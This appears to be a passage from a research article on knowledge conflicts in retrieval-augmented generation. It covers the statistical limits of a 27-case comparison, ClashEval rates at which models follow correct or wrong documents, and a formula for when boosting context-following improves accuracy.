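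Twenty-seven cases are enough to rule out only a large difference. If a single model recognises 36% of 27 contradictions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 18% to 54%. The interval for the difference between the two groups is about −15 to +23 points. Averaging over 13 models narrows the interval somewhat, but all of them answered the same 27 questions, so an unusual set of questions would affect every model's score. The significance test compares the models' averages and does not account for this source of error.

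Miao and colleagues also ran an equivalence test that allowed a difference of up to 20 points. That margin is wide for recognition rates this low, since 36% and 20% would be only 16 points apart. The natural cases may also be relatively easy, because the project used a language model to detect contradictions, and it may have missed subtle ones.

The two groups did differ clearly in faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved text supports. It was 82.7% for natural contradictions and 68.4% for synthetic ones (p < 0.001). Faithfulness is the EnterpriseRAG measure closest to context-unfaithful generation. The benchmark's contradictions are also between documents, and a model can detect that two reports disagree without having any memory of the fact. Even a perfect match between the groups would therefore not show that edited facts reproduce conflicts between a document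 and the model's memory.

### When following the document is the error

In an edited-fact test, a high context-following score means the model followed false statements. In CUB, Command A followed every conflicting CounterFact context, so its context-use score was 100% and its accuracy on the same questions was 0%.

*ClashEval* (2024) reports separately what models did when only the document was right and when only the model's own earlier answer was right, which such a score does not distinguish. The table gives percentages, and the remaining answers matched neither source.

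| Model | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept memory answer | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 4.2 | 31.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 5.1 | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 4.1 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 62.6 | 23.7 |

All five models gave up a correct answer for a wrong document in 31% to 63% of cases. They made the mistake that the two-part account tries to explain, keeping a wrong answer from memory despite a correct document, in only 4% to 7%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer ones that Jeripity Venkata tested follow a single false sentence even more readily.

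GPT-4o and Claude Opus were almost equally good at using correct documents, but GPT-4o gave the context answer about twice as often when the document was wrong. A test that used only false documents would measure how often each model adopts a wrong answer from its context. It would therefore rate GPT-4o as much more faithful to its context, even though the two models are about equally likely to leave a correct document unused in RAG.

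The same problem affects any intervention that researchers judge by context following. Suppose that either the document or the model's memory is right, but not both, and that the document is right in a share $q$ of cases. If the model follows correct documents at rate $f$ and keeps correct memories at rate $k$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q f + (1-q)\,k.$$

A change that made the model follow every document would raise $f$ to 1 and lower $k$ to 0, so its accuracy would be $q$. This is an improvement only if

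$$q > \frac{k}{1 - f + k}.$$

The threshold is 77% for GPT-4o, with $f = 0.903$ and $k = 0.327$, and 86% for Claude Opus. If documents that conflict with the model's memory are right less often than this, an intervention with a perfect context-following score would make the system's answers worse. The threshold is higher for Claude Opus because it rejects wrong documents more often, so always following the context would lose more correct answers.

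An experiment on heads or feed-forward layers can avoid this problem by measuring $f$ and $k$ separately. This requires giving the model true documents on questions it gets wrong and false documents on questions it gets right, then applying the same intervention in both cases. If suppressing a late layer raised $f$ and left $k$ unchanged, it would have fixed the failure that retrieval developers care about. If $k$ fell as well, the model would also have become easier to mislead, and its score on a dataset made only of edited facts would rise partly for that reason.
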